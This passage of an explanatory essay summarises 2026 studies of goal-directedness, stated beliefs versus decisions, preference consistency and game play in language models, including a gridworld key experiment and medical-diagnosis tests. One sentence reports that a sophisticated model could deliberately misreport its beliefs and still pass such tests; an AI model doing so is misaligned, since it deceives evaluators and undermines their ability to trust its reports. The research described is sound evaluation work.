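of attempts. If it succeeds in only 70 per cent, something other than reading and arithmetic is missing. (These numbers are invented.) Everitt and colleagues found that this kind of goal-directedness is distinct from performance and carries over from one task to another, according to Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The calculation assumes that we have listed every ability the task needs. Keeping track of three results at once may be an ability too, and a model that lacks it will look unmotivated.

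Arghal and colleagues looked for goals in a model's behaviour and in its internal numbers. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, and had it move one square at a time through grids that it read as text. It could always see the whole grid, so hidden walls couldn't explain a wrong move. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares a side and from open floors to mazes. There were ten grids for each combination, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

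The model's moves were on a shortest path to the goal 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. The share was 100 per cent on grids without walls and two-thirds in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67 per cent of the time, while a traveller with no preference would do so about half the time.

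Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instruction competes with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. This is a conjecture, but the model's behaviour fits it, and also resembles the way people lurch when they step onto a broken escalator. The effect was small, however. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of attempts in the grid with no door, so it usually followed the instruction.

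### Looking for the map inside

To find out what the model "believed" about the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network to predict the contents of each square from the first model's internal numbers. The second network was correct about 70 per cent of the time. On average, it placed the traveller and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids, but it was less accurate with walls.

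This lets them check whether a wrong move would have been right on the map recovered from the model. On average, 58 per cent of wrong moves would have been. Some of these failures may therefore come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. But there are only four possible moves, and often two of them lead towards a goal, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. The model's moves also usually fitted the real grid better than they fitted the recovered map, so the map evidently leaves out some information the model was using.

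A similar network could decode some of the model's plans. Before the model reasoned in words about its route, the network predicted the model's next five moves exactly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. After the reasoning, the network was better at predicting the next move (66 per cent, up from 42) but worse at predicting longer sequences.

This is progress, since Rajcic and Søgaard had tried and failed to read tasks from the inside of small networks. But it falls short of finding a goal, because the model could represent where the goal square is without aiming for it. The best evidence would be that changing the internal map makes the model head for a different square. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt at this. Changing a single layer had no effect, and behaviour changed only when they altered every layer at once.

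### Do stated beliefs predict decisions?

A language model's stated probability for something may have no connection to what the model would do. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. Separately, without showing the models their first answer, they asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

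Their test doesn't require knowing what the model values. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only one. If patients like the first turn out to be ill more often, the decision contained information that the stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found some information of this kind in all sixteen combinations of model and problem. They measured its size by how much the model's decision improved a prediction of who was really ill:

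| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the decision |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |

The averages for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are too uncertain to rule out zero. So the stronger models' decisions generally added little to what they had already stated. Their choices also tended to move in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception, Llama on fever.

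The probabilities themselves were less orderly. If a patient has a 30 per cent chance of a certain symptom, and the chance of illness is 50 per cent with the symptom and 10 per cent without it, the overall chance of illness must be

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22 per cent

The models often gave overall figures that didn't match the figures they gave for the parts, and those that did well on the decision tests did not reliably avoid this. A model, like a person, can act on its stated beliefs even when those beliefs are inconsistent with each other. Such inconsistency breaks the rules that Savage's theorem depends on.

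Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number could explain many different answers. They tested nine models on kidney disease, the outcomes of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked sixteen questions per case, three about how likely something was and thirteen that called for a decision.

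Many of the decisions were the same choice worded differently. A model might be told that it should act if the probability p is above a third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Anyone who maximises expected points should make the same choice under all three wordings, because 2p − (1 − p) is positive exactly when p is above a third.

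For each case, Smolin and Wilder estimated one degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. They scored the predictions by how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones much lower. For the best models, the answer to a direct question about the probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. When the decision was described as a bet, the weaker models also needed a higher probability before they would act. This effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they illustrate.

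So describing capable models as having beliefs is useful, at least for predicting decisions like these. The two studies are not fully independent, because Bryan Wilder worked on both. Both also concern single decisions with two possible states of the world, which are more like a model answering once than an agent repairing a program. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass their tests.

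Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs depend partly on the reasoning it has just written, which becomes part of its input. They had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of one agent can therefore start with the same evidence but act on different beliefs, so we may not be able to say what a model believes without specifying which copy we mean.

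### Do models have consistent preferences?

An expected-utility maximiser needs a utility function as well as beliefs. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and argued that larger models' choices fit a single utility function better. If so, large models come closer than small ones to satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 axioms.

A forced choice can't reveal a gap in a model's preferences, any more than in a person's. The wording of a question can also affect a model's choice. Smolin and Wilder cite several earlier studies in which models made contradictory choices when researchers described the same problem in different ways. Their own results suggest that this inconsistency shrinks as models improve, which gives some support to Mazeika and colleagues. But Smolin and Wilder tested whether models *follow* objectives stated in the question.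 A model could weigh false alarms exactly as instructed and have no settled view of its own about how bad a false alarm is.

A model's consistent answers about imaginary outcomes are evidence of what it chooses when someone asks it to choose. To find out whether the same preferences guide its work, such as when an agent encounters a failing test, we would have to see whether it gives something up for them during a task about something else.

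### Models and people in the same games

Researchers have begun to use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants, which works only if the models behave like people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare the two in strategic games, where each player's result depends on what the others do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains by betraying the other. In a single round, a player who cares only about their own payoff should betray. People cooperated 37 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent. Models also tended to be more generous than people when dividing money, but they did worse at a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places.

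In guessing games, the difference between people and models is reversed. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If everyone reasons this far, the best guess falls to about 22, then 15, and so on down to 0, the only number everyone can pick without anyone wanting to change. People usually stop after a few steps, while models choose lower numbers.

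Teo proposes a single explanation. Human choices are the textbook solution plus a correction:

human choice = rational choice + δ

The correction δ comes from people's limited ability to compute, as Herbert Simon would have expected. Language models were trained on textbooks, so on well-known games they repeat the textbook solution and have no δ. This explanation is plausible for guessing games. One study in the review also found that, in another bargaining game, models with greater reasoning ability came closer to the theoretical solution than to real people's behavior.

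But the theory that the model relies on remembered solutions doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game. The textbook solution for a single round is never to cooperate. People deviate from that by 37 percentage points and GPT-3.5 by 65, so the model has the larger δ. The theory doesn't fit the generous divisions of money either. Teo suggests testing it by rewording the games, which should make remembered solutions harder to apply, but has not yet done so.

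The evidence is also a poor guide to how the models of 2026 play. Many of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are old by the standards of this field. Few of the studies' summaries give the size of the difference between models and people, and several studies took their human results from earlier publications instead of running both groups together. One study compared models with more than 88,000 people and even found that the models' average play was indistinguishable from that of a randomly chosen person.

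Within their limits, these results show that people and language models depart from the rational model in different ways. They also show that how well either fits depends heavily on what we count as a departure. Someone who shares money may value other people's welfare, which violates no axiom. A player who picks 0 in the guessing game gives the textbook answer, but will lose to someone who picks 22 if everyone else picks about 33. An agent that maximises its chance of winning has to predict what its actual opponents will do, including their mistakes. People seem to do some of this. In one of the experiments Teo reviews, they picked lower numbers against language models than against other people.
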